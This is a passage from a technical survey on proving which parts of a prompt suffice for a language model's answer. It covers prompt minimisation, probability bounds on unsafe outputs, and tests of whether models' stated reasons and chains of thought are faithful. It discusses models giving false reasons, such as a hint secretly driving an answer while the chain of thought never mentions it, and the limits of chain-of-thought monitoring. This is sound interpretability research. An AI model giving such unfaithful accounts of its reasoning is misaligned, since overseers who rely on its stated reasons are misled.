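The features can be sentences or paragraphs as well as single tokens, as in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025). With sentences as features, the deletion algorithm would need 100 verifier calls for a prompt containing a 100-sentence document, instead of several thousand, but it is harder to say which replacements for a whole sentence are allowed.

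### Greedy rationalisation

The search for small subsets that explain generated tokens goes back at least to Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*. They define the best rationale for a token yₜ as the smallest set S of earlier tokens for which

the most likely next token, given only the tokens in S, is yₜ.

The earlier tokens include those the model has generated, so every token of a response has its own rationale. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard. Their method, greedy rationalisation, builds a small one step by step:

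1. Start with no tokens.
2. Try adding each remaining token in turn, and keep the one that raises the probability of yₜ the most.
3. Stop when yₜ is the most likely next token. Otherwise, return to step 2.

In one example, the target is "bark" and the rationale so far is "dogs". Adding "The" gives "bark" a probability of 0.04, "hungry" gives 0.13 and "loud" gives 0.41, so the method adds "loud". In a sentence about a court case, GPT-2 could predict "constitutionality" from just "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the". The method needs only the model's probabilities. Finding a seven-token rationale in a 60-token context takes about 400 runs of the model, but each run is short because its input contains few tokens.

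As with masked reviews, these incomplete contexts are unlike the model's training data. In principle, the probability of the next token given only part of the context is an average over everything the missing words could be, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each possibility. That average has far too many terms to compute, so Vafa and colleagues give the model the incomplete context instead. Ordinary GPT-2 predicts poorly from such contexts. When its only input is the word "the", placed somewhere other than at the start, its top prediction for the next word is "the" again.

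To correct this, they trained GPT-2 further on texts with words randomly removed. The model then gave sensible predictions for incomplete contexts, and its predictions for complete contexts got no worse. As with Hase and colleagues' remedy, the rationales explain the retrained model rather than the original.

To test whether the rationales pick out the right words, Vafa and colleagues wrote short passages in which the last word depends on a much earlier one. One passage begins with a flight landing in Japan, continues with an irrelevant remark about a dream, and ends with "I was staying in the capital,", after which GPT-2 predicts "Tokyo". Greedy rationales averaged 7.1 tokens, compared with 14.5 for the best of six methods based on gradients or attention. On 40 passages where exhaustive search was feasible, the greedy rationales were about 1.2 times as long as the shortest possible ones.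 All the greedy rationales contained the decisive word, but 57% also contained at least one word from the irrelevant remark, compared with 87% or more for the other methods.

They also compared the rationales with the words people had chosen as most helpful for guessing the last word of a story passage. Greedy rationales averaged 17.9 tokens and matched the human choices better than the other methods' rationales did, but the overlap was modest, with an F1 score of 0.35 out of 1.

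A rationale of this kind is sufficient in a much weaker sense than the one a verifier proves. The method tests only one input, the context with every token outside the rationale removed. Even if the retrained model averaged perfectly over the missing words, "Tokyo" could be the top prediction on average but not for many individual texts. For example, a passage could keep "Japan" and "capital" but mention a later flight to France in between, and the model should then predict "Paris". The method also never checks whether a token it added early has become unnecessary, so a rationale may not be minimal even for its own test.

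### Cutting prompts down

Recent work on prompt minimisation applies a similar test to whole responses. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, studied a prompt that instructs a model to turn programming requests into logical formulas. The prompt contains a 1,749-character worked example, and they wanted to know how much of that text the model needs.

They used delta debugging, a software testing technique that shrinks an input while preserving some behaviour of the program. It splits the text into pieces and checks whether any piece alone preserves the behaviour. If none does, it tries removing one piece at a time. If that fails too, it splits the text more finely and starts again. It stops when it can't remove any single remaining unit without losing the behaviour. In this experiment, a shortened example passed if the model's formulas for two test requests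 matched the expected ones in both the first run and a repeat.

Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each run at two sampling temperatures, the method removed an average of 65.3% of the characters. The share ranged from 38.4% for one run of Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for one run of Llama-3.3-70B. The method kept formulas and labels such as "P1" more often than explanations of how one request related to the previous one.

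The result is 1-minimal, or locally minimal in Izza and colleagues' terms, so removing several units together might still preserve the behaviour.

The guarantee also covers only the two requests tested and only one way of treating the removed text, deletion. Even for those two requests, it may not hold every time. When Alfageeh and colleagues ran each shortened prompt ten more times at temperature zero, four of the six models always gave the expected result. At temperature 0.5, only three always did.

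The shortened prompts also depend on the model. At temperature zero, 22 of the 30 pairings of a model with a prompt shortened for another model gave usable output, but only eight fully matched the expected result. The prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32b worked for none of the other five models. One model may need text that another can do without, so these subsets describe a particular model's behaviour rather than the information content of the prompt.

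In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) shorten prompts by having a language model rewrite them. The shortened prompt needn't be a subset of the original words, and it isn't guaranteed to be minimal. They accept responses that are similar in meaning, as measured by BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of two texts. On 60 prompts averaging 128 words, their methods reduced the length to between 4% and 25% of the original, with an average similarity of about 0.9. At 4%, only about five words remain, which can hardly carry the details of a 128-word request, so responses that score 0.9 can probably still differ greatly. Juston and colleagues also warn that a prompt that reproduces one response may fail when the task changes slightly.

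### Bounding the probability that a response passes a test

None of these methods proves anything about responses the model could have given but didn't. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) shows that such proofs are possible for a single prompt, even with large models. It computes lower and upper bounds on P, the total probability of the responses that pass a given test. The test can be any program that always returns the same verdict for the same finished response.

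BEAVER records what it has explored in a token trie, a tree in which each branch adds one token to the response so far. The probability of a node is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. The ends of the explored branches form the frontier, which contains finished responses that passed, finished responses that failed, and everything still unresolved. The probabilities on the frontier always add up to 1. BEAVER repeats the following steps:

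1. Pick the unresolved node with the highest probability.
2. If it is a finished response, run the test on it.
3. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and add them as new unresolved nodes.
4. Update the bounds. The lower bound is the total probability of the responses that passed, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total for those that failed.

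The search ends when no unresolved node has a probability above a chosen tolerance.

Suppose a model has to give a short verdict on "great plot superb acting", and the test is whether the verdict is positive. The tolerance is 0.08.

| Node picked | Probability | What happens | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty response | 1.00 | Continues as "good" 0.70, "not" 0.20, "bad" 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
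| "good" | 0.70 | Ends 0.63, "good but" 0.07 | 0 | 1 |
| "good", finished | 0.63 | Passes | 0.63 | 1 |
| "not" | 0.20 | "not bad" 0.15, "not good" 0.05 | 0.63 | 1 |
| "not bad" | 0.15 | Ends 0.14, "not bad but" 0.01 | 0.63 | 1 |
| "not bad", finished | 0.14 | Passes | 0.77 | 1 |
| "bad" | 0.10 | Ends 0.09, "bad but" 0.01 | 0.77 | 1 |
| "bad", finished | 0.09 | Fails | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The most likely unresolved node is now "good but", at 0.07, so the search stops after five runs of the model. The true probability of a positive verdict lies between 0.77 and 0.91. The gap of 0.14 is the total probability of the four unresolved nodes. These bounds prove the prompt safe if the threshold τ is 0.75 and risky if τ is 0.95. If τ is 0.9, the question stays open.

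The bounds are valid after every step, so a user can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no method that expands one node per run can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs. A real vocabulary has too many tokens to store at every node, so BEAVER drops the least likely ones and counts their probability as unresolved.

They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. The prompts included instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the results don't describe ordinary use. A prompt counts as risky if the response has less than a 90% chance of passing, and as safe otherwise. The table shows how many prompts BEAVER proved risky, proved safe or could not classify on two of the tasks.

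| Model | Insecure code: risky | Safe | Open | Toxic text: risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

On the third task, which tests whether a model reveals real e-mail addresses, each model was risky on about half of the prompts. That task needed only 19 model runs per prompt, because the responses were at most 16 tokens. The other two tasks allowed responses of up to 32 tokens and took an average of 1,139 runs for code and 538 for toxic text, or about two minutes per prompt.

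For comparison, Wadhwa and colleagues drew random responses and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. This also gives valid bounds, but it wastes runs on repeated responses. On toxic text, BEAVER proved that 7.6 times as many prompts were risky, with less than a quarter of the runs.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, using the model's internal features to find the branches most likely to lead to harmful text. This gives a proven lower bound on the probability of harm, which can show that a prompt is risky but never that it is safe. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also explores a limited part of the tree of responses and checks properties written in a logic for random processes.

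Longer responses are the main obstacle for BEAVER, because they can have a great many variants, each very unlikely. Lowering the tolerance narrows the gap between the bounds only slowly. For Qwen3-4B on code, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrank the average gap from 0.39 to 0.15 but raised the average number of runs from 219 to 6,126.

### From one prompt to every allowed prompt

BEAVER covers every response to one prompt. Proving that a subset S is sufficient also requires the guarantee to hold for every allowed prompt. Under the property definition, this means proving P(x) ≥ τ for each x that agrees with the original prompt on S.

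When the allowed changes are short lists of substitutes, one could simply run BEAVER on every combination. With 32 prompts running in parallel, the code task took about 4.7 seconds per prompt. If each free word has 16 options, including the original, checking a single candidate subset at that speed would take:

| Free words | Prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 4,096 | 5 hours |
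| 5 | 1,048,576 | 57 days |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10¹² | About 160,000 years |

Even if there is enough time to check all of these prompts, each one must be proved safe, and a single undecided prompt leaves the subset unproven. BEAVER left 120 to 161 of the 300 code prompts undecided, depending on the model.

The alternative is to bound all the prompts at once. BEAVER would explore the tree for the original prompt as before. For each token of a response that passed, a transformer verifier would then compute ℓᵢ, a lower bound on the token's probability that holds for every allowed prompt. This gives, for all allowed x,

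P(x) ≥ the sum of ℓ₁ × ℓ₂ × … × ℓₙ over the passing responses found.

This is a valid proof, but the lower bound on a response's probability gets looser with each token. Suppose every ℓᵢ is 10% below the token's probability after the original prompt. In the small tree, "good" is two tokens including its end marker, so 0.63 becomes 0.63 × 0.9² = 0.51. "Not bad" is three, so 0.14 becomes 0.10. The total lower bound falls from 0.77 to 0.61, and the proof for τ = 0.75 fails. For a response of 32 tokens, the lower bound would be only 3% of the original probability. To keep it at 90%, each token's bound would have to be within about 0.3% of the original value.

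Part of this loss is unavoidable if some allowed prompt actually makes the response less likely. The rest comes from combining different worst-case prompts for different tokens, although the model receives only one prompt for the whole response.

Computing the bounds would also take much longer than running the model. Liu and colleagues' quick rule needed about 13 seconds for a six-layer classifier with one free word. At that speed, bounding all 1,139 nodes that BEAVER expands for an average code prompt would take about four hours per candidate subset. BEAVER's models are far larger than that classifier, and no verifier discussed so far gives useful bounds for a whole model that large.

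Guarantees for every possible prompt do exist for a modified system. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, combine a language model with a small guide model trained only on texts about the permitted topic. The language model proposes a response y, and the system accepts it only if the guide doesn't consider it much less likely than the language model does. After T rejections, it declines to answer. For a response of N tokens, they prove that

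for every prompt x: the probability of y is at most 2ᵏᴺ × T × G(y),

where k sets how strict the comparison is and G(y) is the probability that the guide gives to y. The bound holds for every prompt because the guide never sees the prompt. For example, if the guide gives each token of a ten-token response about tax fraud a probability of 0.01, then with k = 2 and T = 1 the bound is about 10⁻¹⁴.

In terms of sufficient subsets, the empty set is enough to guarantee that this response is almost impossible. But explanations usually need the opposite bound, showing that the original behaviour remains likely. The bound from Emde and colleagues also applies to one response at a time, and they note that adding it up over all forbidden responses is impractical because there are too many of them and nobody can describe the set precisely. The guarantee also explains nothing about the original model,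 because it holds for the combined system, which sometimes refuses legitimate requests.

For existing large models, one can establish a weaker claim by drawing random replacements for the free words and running BEAVER on each resulting prompt. If one draws 299 such prompts and BEAVER proves them all safe, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of the allowed prompts fall below τ. At the speed of the code task, this takes about 23 minutes. Wadhwa and colleagues use the same kind of statistics to estimate how often a model is risky across many versions of a request, but not to find sufficient subsets.

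Refuting a candidate subset is even easier, because a single allowed prompt whose upper bound lies below τ proves that the subset is insufficient. BEAVER found many such prompts on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

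## Can a sufficient subset confirm or refute the reasons a model gives?

When asked why it gave an answer, a language model usually produces a fluent reason, which researchers call a self-explanation. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives grounds for doubting self-explanations. The model writes the explanation by the same process that produced the answer, without any information about how that process worked. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so a check of the explanation has to use the exact prompt that produced the original answer.

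A sufficient subset comes from a separate calculation, so we can compare it with the words the model names.

### Three checks on a stated reason

Suppose a model classifies "great plot superb acting" as positive and gives "superb" as its reason. This statement could mean several things, and each meaning requires a different check.

| Check | What a failure refutes |
|---|---|
| Are the named words sufficient? | "These words were enough for my answer." |
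| Is each named word relevant? | "This word counted towards my answer." |
| Is every unnamed word unnecessary? | "No single word I left out was essential." |

One verifier call determines whether the words a model names as its reasons are sufficient. If the verifier finds a counterexample, every sufficient subset contains at least one word that the model didn't name. This follows from La Malfa and colleagues' theorem on biased decisions.

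Checking whether each unnamed word is necessary takes one verifier call per word, with only that word free to vary. The check helps only when the named words are insufficient, because otherwise no unnamed word can be necessary, and even then it may find nothing. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a classifier outputs 1 if at least two of its first three features are 1, and all three are 1. A model that named only the first feature would have left something out, but neither of the other two is necessary, since either one, together with the first, is enough for the output to be 1.

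Relevance is harder to check, because a word is relevant if any minimal sufficient subset contains it. Huang and colleagues show that deciding this is NP-hard even for some simple classifiers whose sufficiency checks take only polynomial time. They also prove that if removing a feature from a sufficient set makes it insufficient, that feature is relevant. When a model names five words, six sufficiency checks can therefore be enough: one for the whole set and one with each word left out. A word may still be relevant even if the set remains sufficient without it. For example, if the model names "great" and "superb", and each is a minimal sufficient subset by itself, both are relevant even though the set remains sufficient when either is removed.

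All these results hold only for the chosen set of allowed changes. If more changes are allowed, an insufficient subset stays insufficient and a necessary word stays necessary, but whether a word is irrelevant can change in either direction. When only synonyms were allowed as replacements, the empty set was sufficient for the toy review, which made every word irrelevant, including those that obviously determined the class. Irrelevance under those replacements therefore doesn't show that the model gave a false reason.

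### The evidence and the hint

In this example, a multiple-choice question comes with a passage in which one sentence, e, is good evidence for answer B. A line at the end, h, reads "Hint: B". The allowed changes replace e, h or both with neutral sentences and leave everything else fixed. Three models answer B, and each states that it relied on e. The table shows how they behave and includes, for comparison, a fourth model that depends on e alone.

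| The model answers B if the prompt contains | e replaced | h replaced | Both replaced | Minimal sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | B | Other | Other | {h} |
| both e and h | Other | Other | Other | {e, h} |
| e or h | B | B | Other | {e} and {h} |
| e | Other | B | Other | {e} |

For the model that needs only the hint, e is irrelevant, so the claim is refuted. For the model that needs both, e is relevant, so the claim is true but incomplete. The checks show that {e} is insufficient and that h, which the claim leaves out, is necessary.

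The model that needs either the evidence e or the hint h passes because {e} is sufficient, e is relevant, and no unnamed feature is necessary. Replacing the hint alone has no effect, as with the model that depends on e alone. The hint may still have caused the answer. Two programs could both answer B if the prompt contains e or h, with one checking for the evidence first, the other checking for the hint first, and each stopping once it finds either. On the original prompt, the hint-first program never checks for the evidence, so its statement that it relied on e is false, while the same statement from the evidence-first program is true. Both programs give the same answer to every prompt, so no test that uses only inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

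*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this problem with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the bottle breaks. Either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. The case is called overdetermination if both rocks strike together, and preemption if Suzy's rock strikes first and Billy's would have broken the bottle only in its absence. The two programs are also cases of preemption. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) defines both terms with structural equations, which specify how each variable in a system depends on the others. A table of inputs and outputs leaves out the intermediate variables that would distinguish the hint-first program from the evidence-first one.

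Relevance has a counterpart in this literature, the NESS test, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) traces to Hart and Honoré. The test counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary element of some sufficient set of events that actually occurred. The paper objects that the test does not define "sufficient". A guarantee over a fixed set of allowed changes provides a definition, but the test still counts both e and h as causes, whichever program is running.

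### Finding the hint by changing two things at once

Listing all the minimal sufficient subsets does at least show that the hint is relevant. By duality, finding the contrastive explanation {e, h} also shows this, and may not require a verifier. If replacing either e or h alone never changes the answer, but some replacement of both does, then both are relevant.

When the lists of substitutes are short, running the model on all single and double changes is quick, as it was for the sampled explanations. This would miss a hint that only mattered once two or more other features had changed, but it is much more thorough than deleting the hint and seeing whether the answer changes.

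The search shows that either the hint or e was enough to produce the answer, but not which one the model used. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, but this stricter requirement doesn't settle the question either. An observer who hears "I relied on e" will probably expect a different answer when e is missing. That prediction is wrong for a model that needs only e or the hint, because the hint still produces B. The requirement therefore rejects the statement from both the hint-first and evidence-first programs, although the evidence-first program's statement was true.

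The standard is still useful if the goal is to predict the model. To meet it, both programs would have to report the full list of minimal subsets, which here means saying that the evidence alone or the hint alone would have been enough. Asking a model for this list seems better than asking for "the reason", because input-output tests can settle whether the list is correct.

### From reasons to words

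The example assumed that the model names e directly. Most stated reasons are free text, so somebody has to decide which parts of the input they refer to. "The acting is praised" might map to "superb", to "superb acting", or to any word that makes the review sound approving. A true reason can fail the sufficiency check if it is mapped to too few words. Mapping it to too many makes the check too easy, since "the overall tone" could refer to every word, and the whole input is always sufficient.

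The size of the units matters too. Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether an explanation of one answer helps a judge, GPT-5-mini, predict the same model's answer to another question about the same passage (*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*). They explained the answers of three small open models on 1,204 pairs of questions. An attribution method picked the most influential sentence or token, and a fixed template turned it into an explanation. The table shows the change in the share of answers that the judge predicted exactly.

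| Model | Sentence named | Token named | Model's own explanation after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +16.9 points | −0.3 | +3.2 |
| Mistral-7B | +9.9 | −1.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.7 | +0.6 | +4.5 |

Single tokens were nearly useless to the judge, which suggests that sentences are the better unit when a model answers questions about a document. Subsets of tokens can still be correct, because they only have to guarantee the answer to the original question, not help a judge predict the answer to a different one.

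Deleting one sentence can change the meaning of another that was supposed to stay fixed. *ContextCite* (2024), which attributes a model's statements to sentences in its prompt, gives the example of a passage about John and Charlie. Removing the sentence that introduces Charlie makes a later "He" refer to John.

Some reasons don't correspond to anything in the input. A model that knows a fact from training may not need the document that also states it. *ContextCite* acknowledges that its method finds no source in that case. The empty set of document sentences is then a sufficient subset, because it already guarantees the answer. If the model cites the document anyway, the relevance check can refute the citation. If it replies "I already knew that", the result is consistent with the claim, but the check can't show where the knowledge came from. Reasons such as "I wanted to be cautious" are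 even harder to check, because no token in the input corresponds to the caution.

### Explanations over internal units

An obvious way to address the two-programs problem is to record each program's steps, which would show which one had read the hint. One can state the same kind of guarantee for parts of a network instead of parts of its input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that are supposed to perform a task. It uses neural network verifiers to prove that a circuit stays faithful to the network across a continuous range of inputs, and also across a continuous range of values substituted for internal components. It defines several kinds of minimal circuit and a property called circuit monotonicity, which plays a role similar to that of monotonicity in the deletion algorithm. These guarantees are much stronger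 than those from sampling, the usual basis for finding circuits.

Examining a model's internals doesn't remove the problem of redundant causes. Every unit in a transformer runs on every input, so the model doesn't skip any steps once it has found an answer. Researchers find out which units mattered by changing them and watching the output, which Mueller points out is the two-rocks test again. Language models have backup attention heads that take over a task when researchers switch off the heads that normally do it. Two separate circuits could each be sufficient for the same answer, just as {e} and {h} were.

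Mueller nevertheless thinks that such tests are still the best available, provided that researchers change units in combination and also switch on inactive ones. When several causes in a network push towards the same output, their effects often add up, so removing one of them makes a measurable difference. Suppose the margin for answer B is −1 with neither e nor h, and that e adds 3 and h adds 2. Replacing the hint then leaves the answer at B but lowers the margin from 4 to 2. If a model works like this, the lower margin shows that the hint contributed even though the answer didn't change, so "I relied on e" is incomplete. The margin barely changes if the effect saturates, because a second cause then adds almost nothing. Mueller reports that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination among the components of a large language model, though examples of preemption were known.

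### Can models name the words that matter?

Researchers haven't yet applied the logical checks to language models' own explanations. In experiments, they mostly remove or change the words that a model names and see whether its answer changes.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked the older open Tulu-2 models to name the most important word for their classification of a text. They replaced that word with a redaction marker and ran the models again in a separate session. They then trained the models on 50,000 examples in which the named word was the one whose redaction lowered the model's confidence the most. The table shows how often redacting the named word changed the class.

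| Model | Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2 7B | Sentiment of tweets | 12.0% | 30.0% |
| Tulu-2 7B | Relation between two sentences | 19.9% | 45.7% |
| Tulu-2 7B | Topic of news | 24.8% | 19.9% |
| Tulu-2 13B | Sentiment of tweets | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Tulu-2 13B | Relation between two sentences | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| Tulu-2 13B | Topic of news | 18.5% | 28.1% |

The figures are low partly because this test measures whether a word is necessary, and often no single word is. In the toy review, "superb" is a sufficient subset, yet redacting it would not change the class. Doi and colleagues provide a rough upper limit. On 1,000 tweets, redacting the word that an exhaustive search had picked changed the class in only 34% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The untrained models therefore found a decisive word in somewhat more than a third of the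 cases where one existed, which is poor but far better than 12% suggests. After training, the smaller model came close to the limit.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested a case much like the evidence-and-hint example. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked Qwen3-8B whether its answer would change without the hint. They chose the questions so that the answer would change in about half the cases, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. They then trained a copy of the model on the results of removing hints. On new questions, the copy correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what it would become in 83.4% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, trained in the same way to predict Qwen's answers, was correct in 58.1%. After training, a model apparently has some advantage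 in describing itself. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, obtained large gains with a related method for reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

Removing the hint tests only whether the hint is necessary. If Qwen would have reached the same answer without it, the correct response in this experiment is "unchanged", even if the hint produced the original answer. A model that learns this task perfectly can predict its own outputs, which is valuable, but it could still be wrong about whether it used the hint or the question to reach its answer.

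### Counterfactuals that models write themselves

A model can also explain an answer by editing the input so that its answer would be different. If the edit does change the answer, it is a counterexample, and the edited features include a complete contrastive explanation. Duality then gives a consistency check that needs only two runs of the model and no verifier. If a model names certain words as its reason and then changes its answer with an allowed edit to other words only, the named words can't have been sufficient.

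Models may fail this check fairly often. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. It found limited agreement between the features the models named and the ones they changed in their counterfactuals. Explanations that a separate method computed from the models' behaviour were substantially more reliable but took far more computation.

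*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checks such edits exactly by using very small input spaces. One task was to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000, which allowed 1,920 combinations. The researchers ran seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, on every combination, so they knew the smallest edit that would change each answer. The models found that edit in only 2.9% of cases on average. Their edits usually changed the answer but were much larger than necessary. When o3 had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it proposed the largest house in the data set 46% of the time.

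Asking for the smallest edit raised the share of exact answers to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. But most of the edits were then too small to change the answer. On the income task, the share that changed it fell from 97% to 36%. "Smallest" here refers to how far the values move, whereas a contrastive explanation is minimal in the set of features it changes, so a model could do better on one than on the other.

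Newer results are more encouraging about larger models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters on film reviews and sentence pairs. Each doubling in size was associated with a 12-percentage-point rise in how often a model's edit changed its own answer. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relation between a model's general ability and its score, but they asked for the smallest successful edit, which is much harder to find than any edit that works.

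Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to identify its key reasons before editing. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as evidence, but they changed the model's answer less often. Judging explanations by how sensible they look is therefore risky, because a model can learn which words a person would cite even if its own answer doesn't depend on them.

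### Scoring citations by removal and by isolation

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, come closest to testing both necessity and sufficiency. Their models answer questions about long documents and cite sentences for each statement. A citation E for a statement r, taken from a document C, receives the score

log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E).

The score is high if the statement is likely when the model sees only the cited sentences and unlikely when it sees everything except them. Training the model on the highest-scoring of ten candidate citations raised its citation quality from 73.8 to 79.1 on a standard benchmark, where GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported each statement.

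Suppose a document supports a statement through either e or h, and the statement has probability 0.9 when at least one of them is present and 0.1 when neither is. Citing e alone scores log 0.9 − log 0.9 = 0, because the remaining document still contains h. Citing both scores log 0.9 − log 0.1, or about 2.2. Citing both therefore scores higher, which is what we want in the evidence-and-hint case, although {e, h} is not a minimal sufficient subset. Even a high score doesn't prove sufficiency, because each half of the score tests only one altered document.

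### Training a small model to find minimal reasons

In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to find minimal sufficient subsets for another system's decisions rather than their own. The system, GlassGate, is a hand-written program that allows or blocks an AI agent's actions, such as sending a file to an outside address. It applies nine rules to ten features of each request, including the tool, the destination and the user's role. Because only 124,416 requests are possible, a computer can list every minimal sufficient subset for every decision.

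The language model is given one request and the decision, but not the rules. It can use up to 30 turns to get GlassGate's decision on altered requests or to check whether sets of features are sufficient. It must then name a minimal sufficient subset. Plausible guesses do badly because a blocked request contains on average 3.55 suspicious-looking details that are not in any minimal sufficient subset.

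Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on worked examples from the deletion algorithm and from two large models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The table compares the results on the same 64 decisions. All the language models were told to remove any feature that wasn't needed.

| Method | Minimal and sufficient | Sufficient | Altered requests tried | Sufficiency checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0% | 25% | 0 | 21.8 |
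| Trained on 148 examples from large models | 53% | 78% | 3.5 | 25.5 |
| Trained on 148 examples from the algorithm | 69% | 100% | 0 | 10.2 |
| Trained on 2,000 examples from the algorithm | 92% | 98% | 0 | 10.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no special training | 81% | 91% | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Changing one feature at a time | 52% | 52% | 28.0 | 0 |
| Deletion algorithm | 100% | 100% | 0 | 10.0 |

Redundancy can make a removal test fail, as the method that changes one feature at a time shows. It finds exactly the necessary features, which form a sufficient subset only when the decision has just one minimal sufficient subset. In GlassGate, 52% of requests have more than one, so the method fails on them. Overdetermined decisions are common in this program even though it has only nine rules, but its designers wrote those rules to overlap.

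The small trained model had mostly learned a fixed routine of about ten checks, because GlassGate has ten features, and it made ten even for a policy with three. On three public policies it had never seen, 94% of its answers were still sufficient, but only 48% were minimal. Haiku, with no training on the task, was exactly right on all 47 decisions from those policies.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it examples. Adding features can never make a sufficient subset insufficient, so when their first reward gave too much weight to sufficiency, the model learned to pad its answers with extra features. With a corrected reward, accuracy on the 64 decisions rose only from 53% to 56%, and in a second run from a different starting model it fell to 6%. Using a sufficiency test to train models to explain themselves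 would likewise reward them for listing every feature.

The deletion algorithm solves the task perfectly with the same tool, so using a language model here only tests what it can learn. The hard part is checking sufficiency, which the tool can do because GlassGate is small enough to enumerate. For a language model's answer to an ordinary prompt, a trained explainer could propose a subset of the words, and a few runs of the model might refute it, but proving the subset sufficient would still require the missing transformer verifier.

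## Can the same check be applied to a chain of thought?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. This text becomes part of the input from which the model computes its answer, so it can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Developers hope to catch bad behaviour by monitoring chains of thought, but this works only if a chain reflects what produced the answer.

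We can ask whether a given chain of thought determines the answer regardless of what the prompt contains, and whether anything in the prompt affected the answer without appearing in the chain.

### The chain as a sufficient subset

Write p for the prompt, c for the chain and f(p, c) for the answer the model gives after reading both. The chain is sufficient if

for every allowed prompt x: f(x, c) = f(p, c).

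We can apply the definition for text classifiers to a chain of thought by fixing the chain's tokens and letting the prompt's tokens vary. Suppose the prompt asks for the price of three tickets at 4 dollars each, and the chain is "3 × 4 = 12". We change the prompt to five tickets, keep the chain and let the model answer. If it still answers 12, it followed the chain. If it answers 20, it used the new prompt instead, so the chain isn't sufficient.

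It is sensible for the model to go back to the question when the chain doesn't match it, so this failure isn't evidence that the chain is misleading. A more informative test keeps the question fixed and varies only the parts of the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a hint. It should also remove any closing statement such as "so the answer is B" from the chain. Otherwise the model can copy the letter, and those few words alone may be a sufficient subset.

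Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, use an even stricter definition. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, in which the prompt 2 × 9 − 19 leads to the step 18 − 19 and then to the solution 96. A model reasons "stepwise" if its solution follows from the step alone for every combination of prompt and step. Models trained on clean examples came close to meeting this definition. When too many of the steps in the training data were wrong, the models learned to ignore the step and compute the solution from the prompt.

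Wang and colleagues measured this on samples of 1,000 prompts, but their task has only about 1.8 million prompts, few enough to test them all and get a proof. At a million inputs per second, a computer could check one step against every prompt in about two seconds. Ordinary prompts have far too many variants to check this way.

### Why a pass does not show that the chain produced the answer

Suppose a model answers A to a question but switches to B when we add "Hint: B" to the prompt, and its chain of thought never mentions the hint. The hint could have affected the answer in two ways, which two tests distinguish.

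| How the hint acts | Answer with the old chain, hint removed | Answer with a new chain, hint removed |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the hint directly when it answers | A | A |
| The hint changes the chain, which then fixes the answer | B | A |

If the hint influences the answer through the chain, the chain passes the sufficiency check without revealing the hint. The chain might consist of plausible arguments for B that the model would never have written without the hint.

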